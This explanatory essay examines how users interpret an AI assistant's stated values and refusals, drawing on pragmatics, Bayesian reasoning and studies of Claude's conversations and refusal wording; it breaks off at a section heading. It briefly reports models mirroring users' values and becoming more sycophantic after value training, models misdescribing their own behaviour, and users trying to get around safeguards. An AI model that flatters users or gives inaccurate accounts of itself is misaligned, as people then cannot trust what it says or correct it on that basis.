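# How users read an AI assistant's stated values and refusals when context changes them

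## How listeners work out what a speaker endorses, and how context changes the answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may write that it values honesty, or that it won't help with a request. A reader can take either statement as a sign of what the assistant thinks is right and how it will behave. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that deals with meaning in context, studies how people draw such conclusions from words. Such conclusions are harder to draw about assistants because several parties shape each reply. A developer trains the underlying language model, and an operator (a business or developer that deploys the assistant) usually adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user rarely sees.

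Suppose a hardware retailer runs an assistant on its website. A customer writes that he has lost the key to his garden shed and asks how to open the padlock. The assistant replies, "I can't help with opening locks."

The customer may conclude that the assistant endorses a norm against teaching strangers to open locks, meaning that it holds the norm as its own rather than just reciting, obeying or performing it. He may instead conclude that the retailer or the developer disapproves or fears a lawsuit. Or he may only predict that rewording the question won't help. Any of these can be true without the others. If the retailer has banned the subject and the assistant has no objection to it, the prediction is right but the conclusion about the assistant's own values is wrong.

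### From the words to what the speaker means

The standard account of how hearers go beyond the literal words comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In his opening example, a speaker says that a friend who has started work in a bank likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer must work out what the speaker implies by mentioning prison, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation.

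Grice starts from the idea that talk is normally a joint activity with an accepted purpose, and that each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose requires at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims. Under Quantity, a speaker should say as much as the purpose requires and no more, though Grice was less sure of the "no more" part. Under Quality, a speaker should not say what he believes is false or lacks evidence for. Relation is about being relevant, and Manner is about being clear, brief and orderly. Grice thought the same expectations apply outside language. For example, a mechanic who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six.

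A driver who has run out of petrol asks a passer-by for help, and he says there is a garage round the corner. In *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, Blome-Tillmann explains how the driver can infer that she can buy petrol there. A garage is no use to her unless it is open and sells petrol. The passer-by is cooperative and would not give a useless answer. He has also done nothing to stop her thinking that she can buy petrol there, so she can conclude that this is what he meant. Grice's own schema adds that the speaker must expect the hearer to be able to work this out. Both authors claim only that someone could reconstruct the reasoning this way if asked to justify it, not that people run through the steps in their heads.

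Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, describes this reasoning as inference to the best explanation. The hearer asks why the speaker used those words in those circumstances and settles on the likeliest answer, which may be wrong. *Implicature*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Grice's schema also yields implicatures nobody draws. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all do, because a cooperative speaker would have made the stronger statement if it were true. By the same reasoning, it should also convey that "several athletes smoke" is false, but it does not. The entry also questions whether hearers can always presume cooperation, since an interrogator would be foolish to presume it of a prisoner. Grice's steps are therefore better for justifying a reading the hearer already has than for predicting which reading she will reach.

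In the padlock case, "I can't help" literally reports an inability. A customer who believes that the model could describe how a padlock works will find that implausible, read "can't" as "won't", and look for a reason. A customer with no view of what the model can do may take the reply literally. The customer who looks for a reason has several to choose from, and the reply gives him little evidence for choosing among them. Grice held that when the list of possible explanations is open, what the speaker conveys is correspondingly indeterminate.

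The closest case to a refusal in Grice's work is what he called opting out, where a speaker makes it plain that he is unwilling to cooperate in the way a maxim requires. His example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." Implicatures depend on the presumption that the speaker is cooperating, and that presumption no longer holds when he opts out, at least for the information he withholds. The hearer can still infer something from the fact that he opted out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes implicating something, which is expressing a belief in a particular way, from inferring something, which is acquiring a belief. Much of what users conclude from a refusal is inferred from conduct, as when a host sees that a dinner guest has left his meat and infers that he is a vegetarian, even though the guest may not have meant to communicate anything.

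Partial compliance, where the assistant gives general information but leaves out the usable detail without saying that it is refusing, can mislead users about what the assistant knows. Grice imagined two people planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the question requires, and the speaker gives no sign of opting out, so the hearer concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. If the assistant had answered the padlock question with a paragraph on how padlocks differ in quality, the customer should, by Grice's reasoning, conclude that it knows nothing more specific. If it does know more, it has quietly violated a maxim, which Grice warned may mislead the hearer.

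### Taking an implicature back

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradicting himself, and Grice counted this among the features of implicature. The passer-by can say, "There's a garage round the corner, but it's closed," which withdraws the suggestion that the garage is open. Saying that a man is a bachelor but married is a contradiction, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

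Grice distinguished two ways of cancelling an implicature. In explicit cancellation, the speaker adds a clause such as "but I don't mean to imply that". In contextual cancellation, the situation rules out the implication. Walczak (2016), in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*, illustrates the contextual kind with the same garage example. If the hearer only wants to know where she can find a garage, telling her that there is one round the corner implies nothing about petrol.

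Both routes are open to the assistant. It could have written, "I can't help with opening locks. There's nothing wrong with asking; I only cover orders and deliveries here." Or the customer could have begun by asking it to play a grumpy shopkeeper who turns down every request, in which case the same sentence would not suggest any view about locks. The refusal would then be a performative assertion rather than a sincere one, meaning that both sides understand it is not the speaker's own view.

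Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can cancel every implicature. Matthew Weiner argued in 2006 that some cannot be cancelled. *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test* (Blome-Tillmann, 2008) quotes his example, in which Alice sprawls across two seats of a crowded train. Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room, then adds, "Not that you should make room, I'm just curious." The added sentence has the form of a cancellation, but it makes the hint ruder.

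Blome-Tillmann accepts the example but argues for a weaker principle, which requires only some context in which the same words carry the same implicature and the speaker can cancel it. In his science-fiction example, Sarah is testing a beam that pins people to their seats. She asks Alice the same question over an intercom, and when Alice takes it as a request, Sarah sincerely explains that she didn't mean it as one. Colonna Dahlman (2013), in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable*, replies more simply that Sarah on the train never intended to cancel anything, so her words show only that an implicature survives when the speaker doesn't mean to withdraw it.

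Åkerman (2014), in *Infelicitous Cancellation*, raises the opposite problem for the test by describing cancellations that succeed but leave a nonsensical statement. Asked whether he likes his new job, a man says "yes and no", which conveys that he likes some things about it and dislikes others. If he adds that he doesn't mean that, he cancels the implicature and leaves only a contradiction. So an awkward result does not prove that the cancellation failed. Walczak thinks the dispute mistakes the purpose of the test. In his view, it is a thought experiment that theorists use to sort kinds of meaning, and only one of the two routes needs to succeed. Grice himself did not treat the test as decisive.

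The weakened principle seems adequate as a defence of Grice's test, but it is less useful to someone reading a reply. The customer is in one conversation, and it doesn't help him that "I'm not judging you" would work as a disclaimer in another. Weiner's train example is the closer model for an assistant that attaches such a phrase to a stiff refusal. All of these arguments rest on invented dialogues and their authors' sense of what a hearer would conclude. Experiments are needed to show whether disclaimers change what people actually conclude.

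For assistants, it helps to extend the idea beyond implicature. A cancelled inference is any conclusion about what a speaker means or endorses that the listener withdraws because something said or known removes the reason for it. Someone other than the speaker can remove that reason. If a newspaper publishes the retailer's system prompt, which bans the subject of locks, the customer loses his reason for thinking that the assistant objects, even though the assistant has taken nothing back.

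### Exceptions, and conclusions that lose their support

Losing the ground for a conclusion is easy to confuse with discovering that a norm has an exception. Most everyday norms are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but have exceptions nobody has listed in full. For example, "Don't teach strangers to open locks" presumably gives way when there is a fire or a toddler is shut in a bathroom. This is an overridden norm, which the speaker still holds even though a stronger consideration outweighs it in the case at hand.

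The American philosopher John Pollock, who studied how people reason from evidence that falls short of proof, drew the distinction that separates the two. In *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987) and elsewhere, he divided the considerations that can defeat a conclusion into rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Suppose a wall looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. If a reliable friend who painted the wall says it is white, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason for the opposite conclusion to be weighed against how the wall looks. If a red lamp turns out to be shining on the wall, that is an undercutting defeater. Under the lamp, looking red is no longer much evidence of the wall's colour, but the lamp is not evidence that the wall is white or any other colour.

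An overridden norm has the rebutting structure. Suppose a parent tells the retailer's assistant that a two-year-old has locked herself in the bathroom, and the assistant explains how to release the latch. The norm was a reason to refuse, but the child's safety was a stronger reason to help. The norm still applies to the next idle question about latches. A cancelled inference has the undercutting structure. When the customer learns that the retailer's instructions force the assistant to refuse every question about locks, he can conclude that its refusal was never good evidence of whether it approves of lock-picking, but not that it does approve.

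Overriding applies here to what the assistant should do, and cancelling applies to what the listener may believe about the assistant. The parallel between them holds only if these are kept separate. The pairing could also be reversed. A listener's belief that the assistant objects can be rebutted, for instance if the assistant cheerfully explains how to open the same padlock to the next customer. And a norm can fail to apply without being outweighed, as when the lock belongs to a character in a story and there is no property to protect.

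A user who mistakes an exception for a cancellation will see the assistant help the parent and conclude that it didn't mean what it said about caution. If the user instead mistakes a cancellation for an exception, they will read the leaked system prompt and still believe that the assistant has a principle about locks, and that the retailer's business needs outweighed it.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

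Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, quantifies the difference. Researchers in pragmatics already use it to model the kind of inference Grice described. In *Conversational Implicatures*, Unger and Buschmeier (2025) review a family of such models and build their own, starting from the idea that understanding an utterance means attributing intentions to the speaker on partial evidence. In their example, a woman who is offered coffee answers that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this hour. She strongly conveys that she doesn't want coffee and more weakly that she doesn't want cola or tea, with no sharp line where the conveyed meaning stops. Likewise, a refusal about padlocks is strong evidence about padlocks and weaker evidence about car doors and safes.

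All the figures that follow are illustrative. Let *N* stand for the assistant's holding the norm against teaching people to open locks, and *R* for its refusing the customer's request. Before the reply, the customer has no idea whether it holds the norm and puts the probability at 0.5. He supposes that an assistant which holds the norm refuses with probability 0.9, and that one which does not hold it refuses with probability 0.1, through some misreading or excess of caution. After a refusal his estimate should be

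$$P(N \mid R) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Now let him know from the start that the retailer's rule forces a refusal either way. The assistant refuses with probability 1 if it holds the norm and with probability 1 if it does not:

$$P(N \mid R) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

The listener's estimate ends up where it began. In the ordinary case, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 moved the estimate, but the rule makes that ratio one.

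Suppose the customer's estimate that the assistant holds the norm has reached 0.9, and he then sees it help the parent of the trapped child. If an assistant would be equally likely to help in such an emergency whether or not it held the norm, he has learned nothing new about the norm and should stay at 0.9. His estimate therefore remains high when an emergency overrides the norm, rather than returning to 0.5 as it does when the inference is cancelled.

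Real users are mostly in between, since they don't know whether a rule exists. If the customer gives even odds to a rule that forces refusal, and the rule's existence is unrelated to the model's own norms, a refusal lifts his estimate only to about 0.63. The same arithmetic yields his predictions, assuming that each new request is a fresh draw with the same probabilities:

| What the customer knows when the assistant refuses | Probability that it holds the norm | Probability that it refuses again on this site | Probability that it refuses on a site without the rule |
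|---|---|---|---|
| No rule forces the refusal | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A rule may force it (even odds) | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| A rule forces it | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In lower rows of the table, the customer is more certain what will happen on this site but less certain what the assistant endorses. A study that asks users whether an assistant will refuse again therefore doesn't measure what they think it values. Knowing about the rule does give a customer good evidence that someone at the retailer wants the assistant to turn away these questions, but not good evidence of why.

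The assumption that the rule is unrelated to the model's norms could be wrong. Cautious retailers may choose cautious models, in which case the rule itself would be weak evidence that the model objects. The larger difficulty is that the customer doesn't know the 0.9 and 0.1 figures. He has to guess how assistants with and without the norm would behave, and most people have had little chance to observe either kind.

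### Whose position the words express

So far "the assistant" has meant a single speaker. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *Footing* (1979) that the ordinary notion of a speaker combines several roles. The animator utters the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the one whose position they express and whom they commit. In casual talk, one person usually fills all three roles. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the minister is the principal, so listeners don't take the statement as the secretary's own opinion.

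The animator of the padlock reply is clearly the system that put the words on the screen. Authorship is less clear, because the model may have composed the sentence or the retailer may have supplied it word for word in the system prompt, and in either case the developer's training influenced how the model phrases refusals. The principal is even harder to identify. It could be the retailer, if the reply carries out a shop rule, the developer, if it carries out a policy trained into the model, or the model itself, if the model has positions to express. If the customer had asked for a letter of complaint to the lock's manufacturer, the customer would have been the principal.

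An assistant says "I" whether it is expressing the operator's view, the developer's or the model's own, so the user can't tell from the wording whose view it is. A press secretary can show that she is speaking for someone else by saying "the minister believes", and listeners know her job well enough to infer this when she leaves it out. The assistant's user usually sees one voice and no system prompt. Even the full prompt would not show whether a view is the developer's or the model's. A minister and a press secretary have separate histories, and a listener can ask the secretary in private what she really thinks. The developer's policy and the model's dispositions come out of the same training, and the model's answer to a private question comes from that training too.

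The companies may also be the only ones in the principal's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, apply Grice's maxims to conversational systems and sort the systems' utterances by type. One type is the assertive, which on the usual definition commits the speaker to a belief about how things are. Yet they say in a footnote that they incline towards readings that do not involve a mind, and that they remain agnostic on whether an AI system could have one. Someone who shares that agnosticism can still ask a version of the customer's question, which is whether the model refuses such requests across many settings, including those where no operator's rule requires it. If it does, that would establish a stable disposition. Whether such a disposition amounts to holding a value as one's own remains disputed, and a user who writes "it thinks lock-picking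 is wrong" has taken a side, probably without noticing.

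## The values Claude states in real conversations

A customer who receives one refusal can't tell how often an assistant brings up its values, or in what kind of conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the records to find out. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The study measured what Claude wrote and did not ask users what they concluded from it.

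### How the researchers sampled and labelled conversations

The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest. Anthropic has since released several newer generations of models. A language model graded how subjective each conversation was on a four-level scale, from questions with one right answer ("What's the capital of France?") to matters of personal preference ("Should I change careers?"). The researchers kept the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

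To protect privacy, Claude models, rather than researchers, read these conversations and wrote short labels that left out private details. The system then dropped any label that applied to only one or a few conversations and checked the rest again. The researchers therefore had totals rather than individual records, and by default they could relate only two features at a time, such as users' values and Claude's. To include a third feature, they had to draw a second sample of 1.5 million conversations.

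Huang and colleagues counted any normative consideration that guides a reply as one of Claude's values, whether or not Claude names it. If a user complains that her job doesn't suit her and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the labeller may record "personal agency". This standard is much weaker than endorsement, and the researchers say they are describing patterns in replies rather than properties of the model. They counted users' values only when stated outright, which helps explain why they found at least one value of Claude's in 98.6% of conversations but at least one of the user's in only 45.1%.

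The labelling produced 3,307 distinct values for Claude, counting fine variations such as "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" separately. A clustering algorithm grouped values with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and the researchers edited the names by hand. Practical values made up 31.4% of all occurrences, epistemic values (those to do with knowledge and reasoning) 22.2%, social 21.4%, protective 13.9% and personal 11.1%.

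Six reviewers checked the labels from *Values in the Wild* on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases and for users' values in 93.8%. However, judging whether an existing label is reasonable is easier than labelling from scratch, and the researchers did not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used the same extraction prompt with a different model and gave annotators a harder test. Each annotator saw a reply and four possible values, one of which the model had picked, and could choose any number of them or none. At least one of three annotators chose the model's value in about 77% of cases, but in only 38% when that value was empathy. The paper suggests that people stop noticing empathy because they expect it from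 every assistant. The labels in *Values in the Wild* are probably good enough for broad patterns, but less trustworthy for any one conversation.

### How Claude's values varied with the task and the user

The most common values were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, and professionalism, which appeared in 22.9%. Transparency, clarity and thoroughness came next. Other values depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology.

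To find such associations, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together (*O*) with how often they would coincide if they were unrelated (*E*), using the adjusted residual

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_{\text{value}})(1-p_{\text{task}})}}$$

where the two *p* terms are the shares of all observations that involve the value and the task. With 3,307 values to compare, they treated anything above 4.33 as significant. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 with the analysis of controversial historical events. For a given strength of association, the residual grows with the size of the sample, so a high score does not mean that Claude shows the value in most such conversations.

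Claude's values also varied with the user's. When users voiced authenticity or efficiency, Claude tended to voice the same value. When they voiced "deception", mostly while trying to get around Claude's safeguards, Claude's associated values were "ethical integrity", "harm prevention" and "honesty". Claude showed the same value as the user in about 20% of supportive exchanges, 15.3% of exchanges where it reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% of exchanges where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the mirroring is suitable responsiveness or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Either way, a reply that reflects a user's own value is weak evidence that Claude would have raised that value if the user hadn't.

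A separate label recorded how Claude treated the user's values. It covered values that users strongly implied as well as those they stated, and it applied to 64.3% of the subjective conversations:

| How Claude treated the user's values | Share of all subjective conversations | Share of those where the user showed a value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
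| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The labeller partly overstated Claude's support. Reviewers found that it often recorded strong support when Claude was only writing persuasive text on request, such as a social media post. Similarly, when Claude wrote a prayer, it might record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values. In both cases, the labeller could mistake what the previous section calls performative assertions for sincere ones.

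The number of replies labelled strong resistance also differs from the number of refusals. The researchers told the labeller to use that label for every refusal and for replies that openly challenge the user's values, but the labeller didn't follow this rule in their own worked example. In a conversation from a public collection of ChatGPT logs, a user asks for proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The assistant declines to take a position and summarises both sides, then does so again when the user insists. The labeller recorded neutral acknowledgement rather than strong resistance.

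How often a model resists also depends on what people ask it for. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted in 9.5% of its conversations, about three times the rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its users used it more for academic and creative writing. In creative writing conversations, Opus strongly resisted 7.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the main sample and 10.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model's reputation for strictness may therefore partly reflect what its users ask for.

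### Values stated outright

Huang and colleagues ran a second extraction, limited to what Claude explicitly said about its beliefs, preferences or intentions, to separate statements from conduct. In the currency-trading example, the first extraction identified humility about Claude's own knowledge, respect for religion, neutrality and deference to experts. Claude stated only the humility and the deference outright.

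| Value | Stated or shown | Stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 2.5% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 3.1% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 4.0% |

Part of this drop occurred because the researchers told the labeller to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism in the second extraction. The change in ranking is more informative. "Intellectual honesty" was the fourth most commonly stated value, at 2.6%, but was not among the ten values that 3.5 Sonnet expressed most often overall. "Harm prevention" was also on the list of commonly stated values.

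Claude stated values more often when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted, so its statements about itself give users an unrepresentative sample of its values. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude states a value in 60% of the conversations where it resists or reframes and in 20% of the others. It resists or reframes in 12% of conversations, but these would make up 29% of the conversations in which it states a value. A user who often tests Claude's limits would hear a good deal about ethics, while one who uses it to edit job applications might hear nothing about values, even though Claude's standards of clarity and professionalism shape every reply.

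The values Claude states when it refuses are a reasonable guide to what it will refuse, but a poor guide to what it will prioritize when it helps. Huang and colleagues suggest that resistance may reveal the model's core priorities, citing the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values show most clearly when challenged. Training may also teach a model to explain itself when it declines but not when it complies. In that case, the pattern would show when Claude gives reasons rather than which values matter most to it. The study cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

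Anthropic later repeated the exercise on newer models in *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), which covers 309,815 conversations spread evenly over Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and 20 languages. The researchers condensed the earlier list to 339 values and looked for groups that tend to appear together. Four axes, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution, captured 15% of the variation between conversations after the researchers controlled for task, topic and the user's values. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth by 0.17, so the models differ far less from one another than conversations do. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. People who write to Claude in different languages could therefore form different ideas of its values, although Anthropic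 did not measure whether they do.

Anthropic also says these profiles match how its staff and users describe the models. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* argues that this is not an independent check, since Anthropic had itself described the models that way and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic has let outside groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, ask their own questions about samples of conversations, though Claude still reads the conversations and answers the questions.

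### Whether stated values predict conduct

When Claude says it values honesty, a listener usually wants to know whether it will behave honestly. Researchers test this by asking models about themselves and comparing the answers with the choices the models make. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) calls these stated and revealed preferences, terms taken from economics. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that six models' statements matched their actions poorly, and that the size of the gap varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

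People's stated values, like those of language models, only weakly predict their decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to a standard values questionnaire with decisions in concrete scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32 for language models and 0.41 for humans, so stated values account for about 10% of the variation in models' decisions and 17% in people's (the squared correlations). A user who treats an assistant's account of its values much as she would treat a stranger's is making little additional error.

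*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether thinking about their values before acting helps models follow them. In 4,941 scenarios, models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and wrote a dialogue, but the dialogues still departed from the stated values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. A principled explanation before an answer is therefore not good evidence that the answer follows the principle.

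One objection to the questionnaire studies is that the questions were written for humans, so a model's answer about enjoying luxury may mean nothing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He put each item to 25 models 30 times and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40.

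Contreras also had language models rate the same behaviour. On responsiveness, one of the five traits in his instrument, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Model judges can therefore agree with a model's self-description without matching people's judgements. The same problem could affect *Values in the Wild*, where Claude models labelled Claude's replies.

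More recent models do somewhat better on questions about working habits. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed models on 86 everyday tasks and classified 23 habits, such as what a model does when it can't meet all of the user's requirements. It also asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their typical behaviour. Their most frequent answers matched their most common observed behaviour on 50.9% of habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The figure was 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 56.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models misdescribed about half of these habits, even though the habits are easier to verify than moral values.

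Even an accurate answer may not come from self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Answers about capable AI agents in general scored 0.28. On this evidence, an assistant that says "I value honesty" is closer to describing how AI assistants behave in general than how it behaves itself.

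In these studies, a researcher asked the model to state its values. In ordinary use, an assistant often states a value while acting on it, as when it says it won't write a fake review because that would deceive shoppers. To find out whether the statement predicts anything beyond that refusal, researchers would need to see how the same assistant handles later deceptive requests, particularly ones that don't look like fake reviews.

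### What happens when developers train a value in

Developers choose many of the values that assistants express, and training for one can change others. Arora and colleagues studied this by training eight openly available models to express 15 values, including empathy, honesty, privacy and, for comparison, deception. For each value, they collected pairs of answers to the same question in which only one answer expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that answer even when the original raters had preferred the other. Then they had the models write about 212 political issues and counted the values that appeared.

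Training on one value also strengthened related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer in the study's tests, but training on any of the values made them write more like humans and become more validating and sycophantic. Warmth and approval in a model's replies may therefore be a side effect of training for something else, such as privacy or fairness. The models were small by current standards, at 8 to 13 billion parameters, and the study measured their output rather than users' reactions.

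### Inferring values from conduct

If an assistant's statements are a poor guide to its values, a listener might go by what it does. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) compares the choices models and people made on 30 everyday tasks in which nobody mentions values. Six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did each task 100 times, and 100 American crowdworkers did each task once. At least some of the models differed significantly from the people on every task, and all six did on 21 tasks. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks.

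About three-quarters of the people paid 11% more for a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, which most of the models rarely did. When asked to add a tip to a restaurant bill, GPT-3.5 regularly added less than 10%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and the people averaged nearly 20%. A user who delegates these tasks sees only the basket or the total, without any statement about thrift or generosity that might make her wonder whose standard the model applied.

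The method fixes in advance which value each task will bring out, which is also its weakness. A model that picks the cheaper basket may favour thrift, may give no weight to local shops, or may read the request as a search for the lowest price. Refusals of padlock requests are ambiguous in the same way, because several motives could explain the same refusal.

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how much of that uncertainty remains when an observer has a long record of behaviour. They had one model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters moving through a simple grid world. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which run from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil", for a total of 36 profiles. They then trained classifiers to recover the assigned profile from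 over a million recorded steps.

The classifiers identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. The best of them identified the belief system only 34.0% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The classifiers recovered 1.95 of the 2 bits needed to pick out one of four motivations, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to pick out one of nine belief systems. Starace and Soule explain that a motivation appears directly in what an agent collects or avoids. Helping a stranger, however, could come from kindness, the expectation of a favour in return or an attempt to build an alliance.

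The exact figures apply only to this model and game, and the classifiers did worse on behaviour from other models. The characters' beliefs were also roles, which the model did not always play faithfully. In one episode, a "chaotic evil" character is offered power over helpless prisoners and reports the abuse to the authorities. The paper attributes this to the model's safety training. An observer who concluded that the character was good would be wrong about its assigned role, though the conclusion might be true of the model.

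## The reasons sixteen models give for refusing

Claude states its values more often when it resists a request than when it helps, so a user may first read them in a refusal. But models can also refuse by citing a rule or a lack of ability, or without giving a reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 replies to harmful requests, 200 from each of 16 models, and sorted the refusals by the reasons given. They analysed the wording of the replies but did not ask users how they interpreted it.

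### One refusal in four versions

The study sorts refusals into four types, those that give no reason and those that cite inability, policy or ethics. The customer who has lost the key to his shed could receive any of the four.

| Rationale | The assistant's reply | What it invites the customer to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with opening that padlock." | Inability, a rule or disapproval could each explain the refusal |
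| Inability | "I can't help with opening that padlock because I have no information about that model." | Nothing about what the assistant values |
| Policy | "I can't help with opening that padlock because my guidelines don't let me discuss opening locks." | The assistant is following a rule that comes from someone else |
| Ethics | "I can't help with opening that padlock because showing strangers how to open locks puts other people's property at risk." | The assistant itself thinks it would be wrong to help |

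If the customer believes the assistant refused because it lacked information, he will expect help as soon as he supplies it, perhaps by pasting in the manufacturer's manual.

When the assistant cites policy, it presents the rule as someone else's, much like a press secretary who says "the minister believes". The shed owner can predict another refusal, but he learns little about the assistant's own values.

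In the ethics version, the assistant presents the judgement as its own, even without the words "I believe", because refusing on account of a harm implies that the harm matters to the speaker. The assistant could naturally add "though I see nothing wrong with it myself" to the policy version, but adding it to the ethics version would leave the customer wondering why it had refused.

The customer can also argue with an ethical reason, but not with a policy. If he says the shed is his own, he answers the objection about other people's property, but the guidelines would still forbid the subject. If the assistant refuses without giving a reason, he can't tell which answer would help.

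The rationales also differ in who is to blame. Li and colleagues draw on the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman and the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who studied how people account for conduct and assign responsibility for it. On this view, the speaker is responsible when the reason given is inability, an outside authority when it is policy, and the person who asked when it is ethics.

### How the researchers coded the replies

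The researchers took 132 of the 200 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, and the other 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The requests covered 14 categories of harm, including defamation, hate, weapons and self-harm. The count of 16 models includes four models twice, because the researchers ran them with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before replying.

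The first of the coding scheme's three layers, the action, records whether the reply delivered all, part or none of what the user asked for. Coders went by what the reply did, so a reply that announced a refusal and then supplied the text counted as compliance. A reply that gave only safer, more general information counted as non-compliance, even if it never mentioned refusing. The study's figure for partial compliance therefore doesn't show how often models leave out the usable detail without saying so, as when an assistant answers the padlock question with a paragraph on lock quality.

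The second layer records the rationale for non-compliant replies only. When a reply gave several reasons, coders recorded the one closest to the refusal phrase. They disregarded "As an AI" unless further explanation followed, so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" counted as a bare refusal.

Any such rule will settle some cases arbitrarily. When a user asked why the president was so stupid, an early Claude model replied that it had no view on a person's intelligence and that it would be inappropriate for an AI system to make such claims. The researchers classified this reply as inability because that reason came first, though a reader could easily see the second as the main reason. They also counted illegality as an ethical reason. A speaker can cite the law, like company policy, without agreeing with it, so some replies labelled ethical may not present a judgement as the speaker's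 own.

The third layer records the wording. A refusal could be explicit ("I won't write that") or implied, and coders noted which of eleven features came with it. These included an apology, an offer of other help, and a "negative stance," the study's term for presenting the request or the intention behind it as wrong.

Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies, 77 of them non-compliant. They agreed on every action and every rationale. On the wording features, their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.953 out of a maximum of 1. They had refined the scheme together through three rounds of pilot coding. Their perfect agreement on actions and rationales therefore shows that trained coders can apply the rules consistently, but ordinary readers might still pick out a different reason for a refusal.

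GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. On the 100 test replies, it matched the human labels for action 95% of the time and for rationale in 93.5% of the 77 refusals (kappa 0.86). It was less reliable on finer features, such as whether a reply recommended a morally better course of action (kappa 0.585). Claude Opus 4.8, tried as a second judge, agreed with GPT-5.5 on rationale about as well as GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels. Anthropic's service refused to process five of the 100 examples.

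### Which reasons the models gave

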